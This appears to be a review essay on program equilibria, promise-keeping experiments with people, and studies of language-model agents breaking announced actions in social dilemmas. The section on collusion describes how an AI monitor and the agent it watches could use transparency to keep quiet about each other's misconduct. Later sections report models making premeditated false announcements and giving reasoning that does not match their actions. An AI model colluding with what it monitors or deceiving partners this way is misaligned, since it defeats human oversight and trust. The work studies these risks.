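A program that sometimes cooperates can do better than one that always defects. The copier sees only one trial run, and the other program may cooperate in the trial and defect in the game. If it cooperates with probability *p* each time, the copier cooperates with probability *q* = *e* + (1 − *e*)*p*, and the other program earns on average

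3*pq* + 5(1 − *p*)*q* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 1 + 4*e* + (3 − 5*e*)*p* − (1 − *e*)*p*².

At *p* = 1 this equals 3. For it never to exceed 3, it must not be falling as *p* reaches 1. The slope there is 1 − 3*e*, so *e* must be at most 1/3. If *e* is 0.4, for example, a program that always defects earns only 2.60, but one that cooperates five times in six earns about 3.02, slightly more than an honest partner.

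The table shows what each program earns against four opponents when *e* is 0.1.

| Program | Exact copy | Reworded copy | Always cooperates | Always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | 3 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| FairBot | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Simulation-based | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.9 |

The simulation-based program loses a little to a program that always defects, because it sometimes cooperates without first simulating its opponent. However, it only has to run the other program, not analyse it. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that it would therefore work against a large neural network, whereas a proof-based program may be unable to prove anything about one.

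The method can fail with more players. If each of the five diners' programs runs the other four with probability 1 − *e*, each run starts 4(1 − *e*) new ones on average, and the process is certain to end only if *e* is at least 3/4. But a diner who always orders the expensive dish earns 2 + 4.8*e*, which exceeds the 3 from keeping the agreement once *e* is above about 0.21, so no value of *e* both guarantees that the programs finish and removes the incentive to break the agreement.

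In some games, it is enough for a program to pick one of the others and run it. Cooper and colleagues describe a three-player game in which this fails because one player must punish whoever defected first and nobody else. If player 1 runs player 2's program and it defects, player 2 may only be punishing player 3 for a defection further down the chain of simulations. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. The sequence determines how long the chain is, so a program can run all the others at every earlier step and find out who defected first.

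### Which agreements such programs can support

Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is a special case of a theorem by Tennenholtz. A player's threat point is the highest payoff it can secure when all the others try to keep its payoff as low as possible. The threat point is 1 for each player in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 2 for each diner. Under the theorem, a set of payoffs is possible in a program equilibrium if and only if it gives each player at least its threat point and the players can produce it by some choice of strategies, each randomising independently if necessary.

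In the proof, all players submit the same text. It lists what each player does if all the texts match, and how the others punish any player whose text differs. The five diners could each submit a program that orders the cheap dish if all five texts match and the expensive dish otherwise. A diner who submitted a different program would get at most 2 instead of 3.

The theorem covers more outcomes than that of Tewolde and colleagues, whose proof relies only on punishments that return play to an equilibrium of the original game. A program can also carry out a punishment that hurts its own owner, because the owner can no longer stop it.

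If they have access to shared random numbers, simulation-based programs, one of the sturdier designs, can support any achievable payoffs that give every player strictly more than its threat point. Cooper and colleagues prove that these programs cannot support some of Tennenholtz's equilibria without shared random numbers.

The range of possible agreements is also a weakness. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium, since two programs that defect whatever they read are best replies to each other. In another equilibrium, one player always cooperates while the other defects two times in three. The first player averages 1 and the second 4.33, but the first could not get more than 1 by submitting a different program. If each player submits the version that favours itself, the texts don't match and both get 1. Readable code makes a commitment believable, but players who want different agreements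 still have to bargain over which one to put into code. Barasz and colleagues leave this problem open, along with the harder case of three programs that must agree how to divide a prize.

Players who want the same outcome need less prior agreement. According to *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), a proof-based FairBot and a simulation-based program also cooperate with each other, and the pair is an equilibrium. Two developers could therefore choose different methods without consulting each other, although both would still have to choose a program that rewards cooperation.

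Simulations give some evidence about which equilibria programs would reach. Duclaux and colleagues first worked out the outcome of every pairing of eight programs, including FairBot, CUPOD and programs that always cooperate or always defect. The equilibria fell into three groups: full cooperation, full defection, and cooperation with a probability of 11/18. They then simulated populations in which programs that earn more become more common, and every population ended in full cooperation. When they added two more programs, 97.5% did. This is encouraging for cooperation, but the result depends on which programs are present at the start, and a real population would also include programs that nobody has analysed.

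### When the other side sees only part of the code

The theory so far assumes that the code a player shows is the code that runs. Barasz and colleagues call perfectly reliable exchange of source code the most artificial part of their set-up. In Duclaux and colleagues' model, each program instead receives a signal that may or may not identify the other program. A player has *undetectable deviations* if it can always replace its program with one that sends the same signal but takes whatever action the player prefers. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can do this, and neither randomises between programs, the only equilibrium outcomes are those of the original game, so both players defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

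If a company can publish one program and run another, the published code is cheap talk. Hardware that attests which code is running can address part of this problem. Testing is of limited help, because a player can change what its program does on every input the tests leave out. As Duclaux and colleagues note, tests deter cheating only if the program cannot tell them from the real interaction.

Programs can cooperate with only partial information about each other. Duclaux and colleagues gave their eight programs signals of varying quality, from 0 (the signal reveals nothing) to 1 (it identifies the other program). They also varied how sure a program had to be that it was facing a suitable partner before it cooperated. When programs had to be 80% sure, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a signal quality of 0.47, and a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared at 0.48. When they had to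 be 50% sure, the threshold was 0.14, and programs that required certainty needed the full text. These signals were based on how programs behave. With signals based on code similarity, the threshold for programs that had to be 50% sure was 0.07. The exact numbers mean little outside this set of programs, and the jump is probably so abrupt because there are only eight programs and all of them require the same degree of certainty.

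### Collusion against outsiders

Duclaux and colleagues treat cooperation between programs as the danger. Some methods for keeping AI systems safe have one system check another's work, or have two systems debate in front of a judge. If each system gains by reporting the other's misconduct, but both would be better off if neither did, they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Mutual cooperation then means that both keep quiet, which harms the people relying on the check. In the simulations, every population above the threshold ended up colluding. Below it, none reached full collusion, and most ended with both sides reporting.

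Duclaux and colleagues conclude that designers of such checks should control how much the systems can learn about each other. But trading partners need transparency to trust each other's commitments, and the same transparency would let a monitor collude with the agent it monitors. A designer might have to keep a monitor's code secret from the agents it watches while letting those agents inspect one another. The evidence comes from eight short programs and an idealised signal, so we can infer little from it about how much language models would have to know about each other before they colluded. Still, the theory gives no reason to expect that agents could use transparency only for agreements that outsiders approve of.

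### Language models as readers of code

Most AI systems are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers that nobody can interpret directly. One network also cannot easily take another as input. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) observe in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* that if two networks took each other as input, each would have to grow to take in the other, which would have to grow in turn. They propose that agents write their policies (the rules by which they choose actions) as ordinary source code for a language model to read. The model is an "approximate interpreter" that estimates what the code will do without proving it. Lin and colleagues credit Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, who tested models in open-source games, with publishing the idea first.

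In one method, a language model receives the other agent's code and writes a program meant to be the best reply to it. Software runs the program and reports errors and scores, which the model uses to revise it. The other agent's model then does the same, and the two models keep alternating. At the end, the method keeps the pair of programs with the highest combined score.

Agents using OpenAI's o4-mini found the best outcome almost immediately in three simple games where both players always receive the same payoff. In a grid-world task where two agents had to collect food together, results were unstable and got worse in later rounds.

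None of these tasks gave an agent a reason to cheat, and the finished programs did not read each other. In one of the simple games, the two programs that Lin and colleagues print choose the same action every time, because each model had seen the other's code while writing its own. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, the best reply to a program that cannot react is to defect, so competent models following this procedure would both defect. Cooperation there would require the submitted programs to respond to each other's code when they run, as FairBot does.

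A language model could read the other program at the moment of play. Its advantage over a proof search is that it can cope with different wording and with code too messy for a proof, but it lacks FairBot's guarantee. No method can correctly predict what every possible program will do. When FairBot cannot find a proof that the other program will cooperate, it defects and is safe, whereas a language model can wrongly predict either cooperation or defection.

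Suppose each player cooperates if its model predicts that the other will. If the model misclassifies a defector as a cooperator with probability *f*, a program that always defects earns 1 + 4*f* on average, the same formula as for the simulation-based program with *f* in place of *e*. A player chooses its own *e* and can keep it small, but *f* depends partly on the opponent, who can write misleading code. If each model also misclassifies a cooperator with independent probability *m*, keeping the agreement earns 3 − *m* − *m*² on average. At *m* = 0.1, that is 2.89, so defecting earns more once *f* exceeds about 0.47. A model that errs in 5% of ordinary cases is well below that threshold, but *f* may be higher against an opponent who looks for cases in which the model fails.

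One of the programs from Lin and colleagues' experiment contains the comments "I am committing to cooperation. Please match me." They have no effect on what the program does, and a proof checker would ignore them. A language model reading the program might take them into account, which would reintroduce cheap talk through the code.

Cooper and colleagues suggest that the programs in an open-source game could be prompts that language models interpret. The commitment would then depend on the model as well as the prompt, so a partner who reads the prompt must also know which model will interpret it. Even then, that model may answer differently from one run to the next.

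An agent can safely use a fallible reader on small programs in a formal language by having it look for a proof and letting a mechanical checker decide whether the proof is valid. Duclaux and colleagues worked this way. Claude models wrote most of their roughly 159,000 lines of code in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, and Lean verified every theorem. An agent that used a model this way would regain FairBot's protection against defectors, but only with partners whose behaviour is simple enough to prove something about.

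## Experiments with people: promises, contracts and enforcement

If players care only about their own payoffs, talking before a one-shot social dilemma should have no effect, and a suitable payment contract should lead to full cooperation. In the laboratory, however, people cooperate much more often after talking, and contracts raise cooperation but leave it well short of complete. Researchers often compare language models with people in such games. The comparison has to cover why players cooperate as well as how often, because people may keep a promise for several reasons.

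### How much talk helps

Balliet (2010), in *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, combined 45 estimates of the effect of communication and found that it raised cooperation by an average of 1.01 standard deviations. If cooperation follows a bell curve, the average person who could communicate cooperated more than about 84% of those who could not. Face-to-face discussion raised cooperation by 1.21 standard deviations and written messages by 0.46, which would put the average person who could send messages above about 68% of those who could not communicate. Language agents mostly write to each other, so the figure for written messages is the fairer comparison. Balliet also found a stronger effect in larger groups, and no significant difference between talking only before a repeated game and talking during it.

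A later review, *Institutions and cooperation*, covers six decades of experiments with nearly 230,000 participants and compares nine design features. Communication and sanctions (rewards or punishments) raised cooperation most.

These averages combine two effects of talk. Talk can help people reach an outcome they all want, and it can lead them to act against their own interest. Coordination games such as the stag hunt isolate the first effect.

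In *Communication in Coordination Games*, Cooper, DeJong, Forsythe and Ross (1992) had pairs of people play a coordination game in which one equilibrium was better for both players. Almost no pairs reached it without messages. About half did when one player could announce an action, and about nine in ten did when both could. But a player who chose the safe action earned the same whatever the other did, and so had nothing to gain by lying about that choice.

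Aumann's objection concerns a speaker who wants the other player to hunt stag even if the speaker means to hunt rabbits. Charness tested that case in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (2000). Most pairs reached the better outcome when the sender wrote the message before choosing an action. Far fewer did when the sender had to choose first, although the receiver saw the same kind of message. The results therefore largely support Farrell and Rabin when speakers have yet to decide, and lend some support to Aumann's objection when they have already decided. A language agent is like a sender who has already decided if its operator has fixed its action in the prompt before it sends any message.

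### Promises about a hidden action

*Promises and Partnership* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2006) studied the second effect with a game in which the speaker always earns more by breaking a promise. Player A can stay out, in which case both players get 5 dollars. If A goes in, player B can keep 14 dollars and leave A with nothing, or roll a die. If B rolls, B gets 10 dollars and A gets 12, unless the die shows a one, in which case A gets nothing. A therefore gets 10 dollars on average when B rolls.

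If A ends up with nothing, A cannot tell whether B kept the money or had bad luck. The two play only once and never learn each other's identity, so B risks neither punishment nor a bad reputation. A selfish B would never roll, and if A expected this, A would stay out.

In some sessions, B could first write A a message of any kind, and in others A could write to B. Charness and Dufwenberg also ran a version in which both players got 7 dollars if A stayed out, which made going in less attractive. Each row of the table covers between 42 and 49 pairs of students in California.

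| Payoff for staying out | Messages | A goes in | B rolls | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 dollars | None | 56% | 44% | 20% |
| 5 dollars | From B | 74% | 67% | 50% |
| 5 dollars | From A | 67% | 39% | 26% |
| 7 dollars | None | 23% | 25% | 8% |
| 7 dollars | From B | 47% | 49% | 31% |

If players were selfish, the rate would be zero in every cell. Even without messages, between a quarter and nearly half of the Bs gave up 4 dollars for a stranger. Messages from B raised all three rates in both versions. Messages from A had no significant effect, so it seems to matter that the message comes from the player who has to act.

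Across the two versions, Charness and Dufwenberg classed the messages of 48 Bs as promises or statements of intent, and 38 of those Bs (79%) rolled. Of the 43 who wrote nothing or made no promise, 14 (33%) rolled. One B wrote "Choose In and I will Roll You have my word" and then kept the 14 dollars.

The gap between 79% and 33% overstates the effect of promises, because people who already intend to roll may be more willing to promise. But the overall rate of rolling rose from 34% without messages to 57% with them. If promises only revealed who was going to roll, that rate would not have changed, so something about writing to A must have changed some people's choices.

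It is less clear whether that something is the promise. *Why do promises affect trustworthiness, or do they?* reports another trust game, in which players who wrote a promise were more trustworthy than those who didn't, even when the experimenters never delivered the message. However, average trustworthiness was no lower in a control treatment that allowed messages but no promises. At least in that game, the difference seems to arise mainly because more trustworthy players are more likely to promise.

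### Guilt about disappointing somebody

Charness and Dufwenberg suggest that B rolls to avoid guilt. In their model, B feels guilty about leaving A with less than A expected. Let *τ* be how likely B thinks A considers it that B will roll. Rolling is worth 10 dollars to A on average, so by keeping the money B disappoints A by 10*τ*. If each dollar of disappointment costs B the equivalent of *γ* dollars, B rolls when

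14 − 10*γτ* < 10, which simplifies to *γτ* > 0.4.

If B's *γ* is 0.6, for example, B rolls only if *τ* is above two thirds. A promise can raise *τ* above this threshold, because A believes the promise and B knows that A believes it. B's guilt from breaking the promise would then outweigh the 4 dollars B would gain. In Farrell and Rabin's terms, guilt makes the promise self-committing.

After the choices, Charness and Dufwenberg paid the Bs for accurate guesses about what the As had expected. In the 5-dollar version with messages from B, the Bs who rolled guessed on average that the As expected 73% of Bs to roll, while those who kept the money guessed 45%. The Bs who rolled made higher guesses in all five treatments. This fits the guilt model, but beliefs may also follow from choices. People who have decided to roll may assume that others expected it, and Charness and Dufwenberg concede that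 their design cannot rule this out.

People may also dislike breaking their word regardless of what the other person expects. A promise creates both an obligation and an expectation, so an experiment that only compares games with and without promises cannot separate this motive from the desire to meet the other person's expectations.

### Keeping one's own promise

Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, separated them by changing some people's partners after they had talked. He had 192 students in Jena, Germany, play eight rounds, each with somebody new. Each round, two players exchanged short messages, and most promised to roll if they got the chance. The computer then picked one of them to choose between keeping 14 euros and rolling, with the same payoffs as before.

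In half of the pairs, the computer also gave this player a new recipient, who had just chatted with somebody else. The player knew about the switch and could read the new recipient's earlier chat. Recipients did not know, so those who had received a promise had the same reason to trust it whether or not they had been switched. If people keep promises only to avoid disappointing such recipients, the switch should make no difference.

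The table shows how often players rolled and how confident they thought the recipient was that they would roll, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Player's own message | Recipient | Confidence player attributed to recipient | Rolled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise | Same person | 0.80 | 73% |
| Promise | New, with a promise from somebody else | 0.76 | 54% |
| Promise | New, without a promise | 0.62 | 52% |
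| No promise | Same person | 0.60 | 52% |
| No promise | New, with a promise from somebody else | 0.70 | 54% |
| No promise | New, without a promise | 0.58 | 56% |

Players who had promised rolled 73% of the time for the person they had promised and 54% of the time for a recipient who held somebody else's promise. They thought the two recipients differed slightly in confidence, but the difference was not statistically significant. Players rolled about as often for new recipients without a promise as for those with one, even though they knew that recipients with a promise expected more.

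The switch also replaced the player's chat partner with a stranger, and people may be kinder to someone they have talked to. The fourth row counts against this explanation, because players who had made no promise rolled no more often for their chat partner than for a new recipient. However, there were only 75 such decisions, compared with 309 in the first row. Vanberg concludes that people prefer to keep their own promises, regardless of what the recipient expects.

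### Expectations that a promise supports

Ederer and Stremitzer (2017), in *Promises and expectations*, object that the switch also removed the promise between the two people. Vanberg's players may have ignored the new recipient's expectations because somebody else had created them. Testing whether people care about expectations they created themselves requires keeping the promise in place and changing only what the recipient expects.

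Ederer and Stremitzer did this with 280 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. One player could write to a recipient, who then chose whether to stay in the game or end it, in which case each player got 2 dollars. If the recipient stayed, the first player could give 0, 3, 6, 9 or 12 dollars, at a cost to her of a third of the gift. Chance determined whether she could give anything, with a probability of either 5/6 or 1/6 that she could. Both players learned this probability after the recipient had decided to stay, and only the first player then learned whether she could give.

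A recipient who fully trusted a promise of 12 dollars would expect 10 dollars on average in one case and 2 in the other. The promise was the same in both cases, because the first player had made it before either player knew the probability. Each first player stated, for each case, what she would give if she were able to.

Players who had made a promise gave an average of $7.08 when the recipient had reason to expect a lot and $6.48 when the recipient did not. This difference was statistically significant, but the difference among players who had written something else or nothing was smaller and not significant. Ederer and Stremitzer propose that people feel guilty about disappointing an expectation only if their own promise supports it, which would also explain Vanberg's result.

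The effect is small. A difference of 8 dollars in what a trusting recipient could expect changed the average gift by 60 cents, and Ederer and Stremitzer estimate that slightly less than half of the participants were unaffected by this kind of guilt. Participants may also have thought their answers ought to differ because each was asked about both cases, though the paper cites another experiment that asked each person about only one case and got similar results. Promisers gave 2.16 dollars more than the others, but that gap again includes differences between people who promise and people who don't.

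The two experiments are compatible. Vanberg held expectations nearly constant and found that people's own promises mattered, while Ederer and Stremitzer held the promise constant and found that expectations mattered. Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Promises, Expectations & Causation*, accept both as causal evidence but call the overall picture incomplete. Most plausibly, people dislike breaking their own promises, and dislike it somewhat more when the other person is counting on them. How much each motive contributes probably varies with the setting, since colleagues have more reason to worry about disappointing each other than anonymous students who exchange a few lines.

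### Fines and payments

Ostrom, Walker and Gardner tested Hobbes's claim that agreements need power behind them in *Covenants With and Without a Sword* (1992). Groups of eight repeatedly decided how much to take from a shared resource that, like a fishery, yields less for everyone when people overuse it. Without communication, groups with large endowments earned only about a fifth of the best possible return. With one discussion they earned a little over half, and with repeated discussions nearly three quarters, although nothing enforced their agreements.

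Some groups could not talk, and so could not make an agreement, but members could pay a fee to fine each other. They used the resource somewhat better, but the fees and fines cancelled out the gain. People punished more than the standard theory predicts, since a selfish player would have left the fining to others. The groups that did best had one discussion and chose to adopt fines. They earned about 90% of the best possible return even after paying for the fines, and members rarely broke the agreement. Groups that had the same choice but decided against fines did much worse. Since groups chose for themselves, part of this difference may reflect how willing their members already were to cooperate.

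Andreoni and Varian (1999) tested binding payment offers in *Preplay contracting in the Prisoners' Dilemma*. Before choosing an action, each player could offer to pay the other for cooperating. Large enough offers make cooperation the better choice for both. An offer could depend only on the recipient's action, which ruled out the more flexible offers that undermine cooperation in Jackson and Wilkie's analysis.

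In the experiment, which used different payoffs, cooperation rose from about a quarter of choices without the offers of payment to about half with them. Theory predicts a rise from none to all. Andreoni and Varian suspected that people's tastes for cooperation and for equal payoffs interacted with the incentives. A contract that would work for selfish players may therefore work less well for people, and it could fail in a different way for language agents, whose tendencies come from training.

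### People who use or face language models

Bogliacino, Buonanno and colleagues (2023), in *Trust in times of AI*, repeated Charness and Dufwenberg's game online with 1,082 people and much smaller stakes. The effect of messages held up: 46% of the Bs rolled without messages and 66% with free-form messages, compared with 44% and 67% in the original.

In a third group, Bs could write their own message or pick one of five promises written by ChatGPT. Both players knew about this option. Bogliacino and colleagues had chosen promises that most people in an earlier test mistook for human ones. More Bs made promises when they could pick one, and more of them rolled than in either of the other groups. But the As believed each promise less, and overall trust was about the same as with free-form messages. Untrustworthy Bs were no more likely to pick a ChatGPT promise, contrary to what Bogliacino and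 colleagues had expected. People therefore seem able to commit themselves by adopting words that a model wrote. But a person made the choice in every case, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model would keep the same promise.

In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 234 people played repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas, most of them against OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which chose its own moves, and the rest against each other. The payoffs were 37, 30, 17 and 0, and each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another. Selfish players could sustain cooperation, because the trigger strategy needs only a 35% chance of another round with these payoffs.

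People who could not chat with the model cooperated in 49% of rounds. They cooperated in 84% with a chat before the first round, and in 85% with a chat before every round. The model started by cooperating in about 90% of games or more in every treatment, so the improvement came from the people. When people chatted before every round, they cooperated about 8 percentage points less with another person than with the model. This gap was marginally statistically significant and faded in the later games.

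Earlier experiments had found a "machine penalty". In one-shot games without communication, people expected an AI partner to be as cooperative as a person, yet they cooperated with it less and felt less guilty about exploiting it. If guilt were the main reason for keeping promises, people should be less likely to keep promises to machines. The high cooperation that Anwar and Georgalos found doesn't settle whether they are, because in a repeated game people also have a selfish reason to keep cooperating. Their comparison between human and AI partners is also limited because pairs of people had 40 seconds to chat while people facing the model had 120, and the two treatments took place at different universities. They also had no treatment in which people played each other without talking.

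Anwar and Georgalos also compared what players wrote with what they did next. Players who had offered to cooperate if the other player did so kept their offer in 94% to 98% of the cases where the condition was met. In one treatment, there were 108 threats to punish where the other player had defected, and players carried out half of them. Anwar and Georgalos attribute this pattern to the human participants, but the figures combine people with the model, GPT-5.2, which made most of the threats and nearly all of the conditional offers. Only 1.6% of the 849 sets of messages that people wrote in that treatment contained a threat, or about 14, so at least 94 of the 108 threats must have come from the model. The figures therefore mainly show that the model kept its offers to cooperate and carried out about half of its threats. How reliably people kept their promises to the model remains unclear.

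### Why equal rates can have different causes

People and models can behave alike on one measure but differ on a related one. In *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (2025), people, ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard played a trust game without promises, in which one player sends points and the other decides how many to return. In the one-shot version, people and models both sent about half of their points, but the models returned between 23% and 32%, while people returned 17%.

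Such differences are common. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) lists fifteen direct comparisons of people and language models in strategic games, each with at least one measured difference.

Two players may also cooperate equally often but respond differently when the game changes, so cooperation rates alone can miss differences between them. Anwar and Georgalos describe a 2023 experiment by Kasberger and colleagues in which pairs of GPT-3.5 agents played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The agents cooperated at high rates and mostly used familiar strategies such as tit for tat. But their cooperation hardly changed with the chance of another round or the reward for cooperating, both of which strongly affect how often people cooperate. GPT-3.5 is an old model, and newer ones may respond more to these changes.

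The same average can also come from different patterns of behaviour. A promise-keeping rate of 50% could come from a group of people half of whom keep their promises, or from a single model that keeps every promise under one wording of the prompt and breaks every promise under another. According to the literature review in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), language models often look human in aggregate but become more deterministic as they become more capable. A thousand runs of one model are not a thousand independent subjects, and their average is a poor guide to what a partner should expect under a new prompt.

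If a language agent rolled in 73% of the cases where it had promised to, like Vanberg's players, there would be several possible explanations. It might have learned in training to keep its word. It might be generous to everybody, in which case it would roll just as often without a promise. It might act consistently with whatever its context contains, in which case it would probably also keep a promise that another agent had written there. Or it might recognise the experiment and reproduce the published result, which it would stop doing if somebody changed the story and the payoffs.

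Vanberg's switch would help distinguish these explanations. An experimenter could let two agents talk, give one of them a new partner, show it that partner's earlier chat, and see whether it treats the promise another agent made there as its own. Ederer and Stremitzer's design could then show whether an agent that keeps its own promises also responds to how much its partner is counting on them.

In both designs, the agent must write its own promise. Shi and colleagues instead assigned the announcements, so the rate at which the models broke them is not comparable with the 27% of promises that Vanberg's players broke.

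## Language models that announce an action and then choose one

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi and colleagues tested whether nine language models would stand by an assigned announcement in six games. They gave each model the rules, its own announcement and those of the other players, who existed only in the prompt. Each model then chose an action once, in private, and the researchers compared that action with its announcement.

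| Game | Choice | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | Cheap or expensive dish | Enjoyment minus an equal share of the bill |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | Volunteer or not | 0 for volunteering, 1 for leaving it to somebody else, −5 if nobody volunteers |
| El Farol Bar | Go out or stay home | 10 for going if fewer than half go, −5 for going otherwise, 0 for staying home |
| Tragedy of the Commons | Catch 0 to 5 fish | The catch, or 0 for everyone if the total exceeds three per player |
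| Public Goods | Give 0 to 5 of one's 5 tokens | Tokens kept, plus an equal share of 1.5 times all tokens given |
| Weakest Link | Effort from 0 to 5 | Three times the lowest effort in the group, minus twice one's own |

Groups had three, four or five players, and Shi and colleagues tested every combination of announcements that could affect the result. They gave each model each situation five times and used its most common answer.

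### Four kinds of broken announcement

The *gain from deviating* is the most a player could add to its payoff by changing its own action while all the others did what they had announced. For player *i*, it is

max *u*ᵢ(*x*, *a*₋ᵢ) − *u*ᵢ(*a*),

where *a* is the list of announcements, *a*₋ᵢ is the same list without player *i*'s, *u*ᵢ is the player's payoff, and the maximum runs over the player's possible actions *x*. At a table of five, the gain is 3.80 for a diner who announced the cheap dish and 0 for one who announced the expensive dish.

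A player can gain from breaking an announcement without hurting the group, so Shi and colleagues sort broken announcements into four classes. They measure the group's outcome differently in each game, for example by the size of the bill or whether the fish survive.

| Class | Player's own payoff | Group's outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Higher | No worse |
| Selfish | Higher | Worse |
| Altruistic | No higher | Better |
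| Sabotaging | No higher | No better |

Suppose three players share a lake that collapses if they catch more than 9 fish. One has announced a catch of 2 and the others have announced 4 each. If all three keep their word, they catch 10 and everyone gets nothing. If the first player catches 1 fish instead, the lake survives and that player earns 1, so breaking the announcement is win-win. If the first player catches none, it saves the lake for the others but earns nothing, so breaking the announcement is altruistic.

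On average, the models broke 56.6% of their announcements. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B had the lowest rate at 29.4%, Google's Gemini 3 Flash had the highest at 68.2%, and the other seven were between 54% and 67%. Group size made almost no difference. When a win-win change was available, models made one 72.9% of the time, compared with 38.4% for selfish changes, 27.7% for altruistic ones and 19.3% for sabotaging ones.

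A model that ignored its own announcements would break 66.7% of them on average. In the three games with two actions, the experimenters assigned each action in half of the situations, so such a model would break half of its announcements whatever it chose. In the three games with six actions, it would break five out of six. GPT-5-mini broke exactly 66.7% at every group size. The average for all nine models was 56.6%, only ten percentage points below the baseline, which suggests that their own announcements influenced them, but not much.

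Two models can break their announcements equally often but behave in opposite ways. With three diners, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-v3.2 each broke half of their announcements, GPT-5 because it always ordered the expensive dish and DeepSeek because it always ordered the cheap one. A low rate of broken announcements is also not necessarily good. In about 80% of the Weakest Link situations, Qwen3-30B kept its announcement even though a different effort would have been better for it and no worse for the group.

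At a table of five, six of the nine models ordered the expensive dish every time they had announced the cheap one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in four situations out of five, Qwen3-30B in two and Llama-3.3-70B in one. These numbers are small, and DeepSeek was one of the six although it never did this with three diners, so the results for a single model in a single game are shaky. Still, they suggest that other diners could not have relied on most of these models when they announced the cheap dish.

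The design of the prompt limits what can be concluded from this. The prompt stated that the model's goal was to maximise its final payout, which in the Diner's Dilemma means ordering the expensive dish, so a model that ordered it was following instructions.

The models were also assigned their announcements rather than making them themselves. Shi and colleagues argue that a model that breaks an assigned announcement would probably break its own as well. This is plausible, but their experiment did not test it. Vanberg's participants treated their own promises differently from other people's, and a model may likewise treat "You publicly announced" as another fact about the puzzle rather than as its own promise.

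Finally, the average gives equal weight to every combination of announcements, including many that agents would rarely reach by themselves, such as announced catches that together would destroy the lake. The 56.6% figure is therefore not an estimate of how often deployed agents would break their word.

### Whether the models acknowledged the change

Shi and colleagues also asked for a brief explanation with each choice. They had another model, GPT-5.1, score the explanations in all 20,428 cases where an answer differed from the announcement.

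| Score | Content of the explanation | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No mention of the announcement | 49.6% |
| 2 | Mentions the announcement but not the change | 4.3% |
| 3 | Acknowledges the change in neutral words, such as "reconsidering" | 29.8% |
| 4 | Uses words such as "lie", "betray" or "defect" | 4.7% |
| 5 | Reasons about privacy, about others also deviating, or in terms of game theory | 11.5% |

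They conclude that most of the models break promises without showing awareness of it, and that this looks more like unreflective pursuit of payoffs than deliberate deception. The scores support a weaker claim, since scores of 1 and 2 make up 54% of all cases but a majority for only four of the nine models. The share is 85% for GPT-5-mini and 89% for GPT-5-nano, two small OpenAI models that account for much of the total. It is 42% for the other seven models combined, and as low as 29% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 21% for Qwen3-235B.

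A model's failure to mention something is also weak evidence that it didn't notice it. The models were prompted to reason briefly, and a model that treats only the payoffs as relevant has no reason to mention its announcement. Some companies also filter the reasoning that outsiders can see. In at least one printed example, the reasoning doesn't explain the action. Qwen3-30B's reasoning supports keeping to its announcement of 0 fish and concludes that "0 is optimal", but its recorded catch is 5.

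### Ten rounds with a private plan

In the one-shot games, no model could plan a false announcement, because the experimenters had written it. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, had agents write their own. They used the same six games, with groups of five agents playing ten rounds. Each round had three stages:

1. Each agent privately wrote down what it planned to do, what it would say and how it would react to the others.
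2. The agents made public announcements one after another, each seeing the earlier ones.
3. Each agent saw all the announcements, along with its own plan, and chose its action in private.

Afterwards, the agents learned what everybody had done and rated each other's trustworthiness from 1 to 5. They saw their own ratings again when planning the next round.

The *premeditation rate* is the share of broken announcements that already differed from the agent's private plan when the agent made them. An agent that announces the cheap dish and then orders the expensive one counts towards this rate if it already planned to order the expensive dish, but not if it planned to order the cheap one and changed its mind after hearing the others.

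The table gives the percentage of announcements that agents broke in groups where every agent ran on the same model. The premeditation rates, in brackets, come from *The Structure of Deception* (Shi, 2026), a thesis that covers the same experiments.

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | 96.7 (99.9) | 26.7 (98.1) | 98.4 (99.8) |
| El Farol Bar | 49.3 (32.3) | 36.6 (73.8) | 98.6 (100) |
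| Volunteer's Dilemma | 29.2 (4.5) | 61.9 (44.4) | 65.7 (87.0) |
| Tragedy of the Commons | 74.2 (54.2) | 53.8 (89.2) | 10.2 (27.7) |
| Public Goods | 25.5 (92.2) | 19.8 (91.9) | 87.6 (94.6) |
| Weakest Link | 15.3 (75.8) | 0 (none broken) | 25.0 (75.2) |

The rates run from 0% for Claude in the Weakest Link to 98.6% for Llama in the El Farol Bar, and each model's rate varies by more than 60 percentage points between games. A partner therefore needs to know how the model behaves in the kind of situation they share.

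In the Diner's Dilemma, agents from every model had planned nearly all of their broken announcements in advance. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, GPT agents mostly changed their minds after announcing. Shi suggests that they meant to volunteer when they said so, then heard others offer too and decided that their own help was unnecessary. This is reasonable for one agent, but if every agent does it, nobody volunteers. Llama agents had the same outcome in the first round, though they had mostly planned to break their announcements. 98% of them did so and no group had a volunteer, so nearly all had offered to volunteer and everyone lost 5.

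### Announcing the expensive dish and ordering the cheap one

GPT and Llama agents both broke more than 95% of their announcements in the Diner's Dilemma. GPT agents typically announced the cheap dish and then ordered the expensive one, and they earned 2.00 per round, the payoff when everyone orders the expensive dish. Llama agents announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one. They earned 2.99 per round, almost the 3 that each agent earns when all five order the cheap dish.

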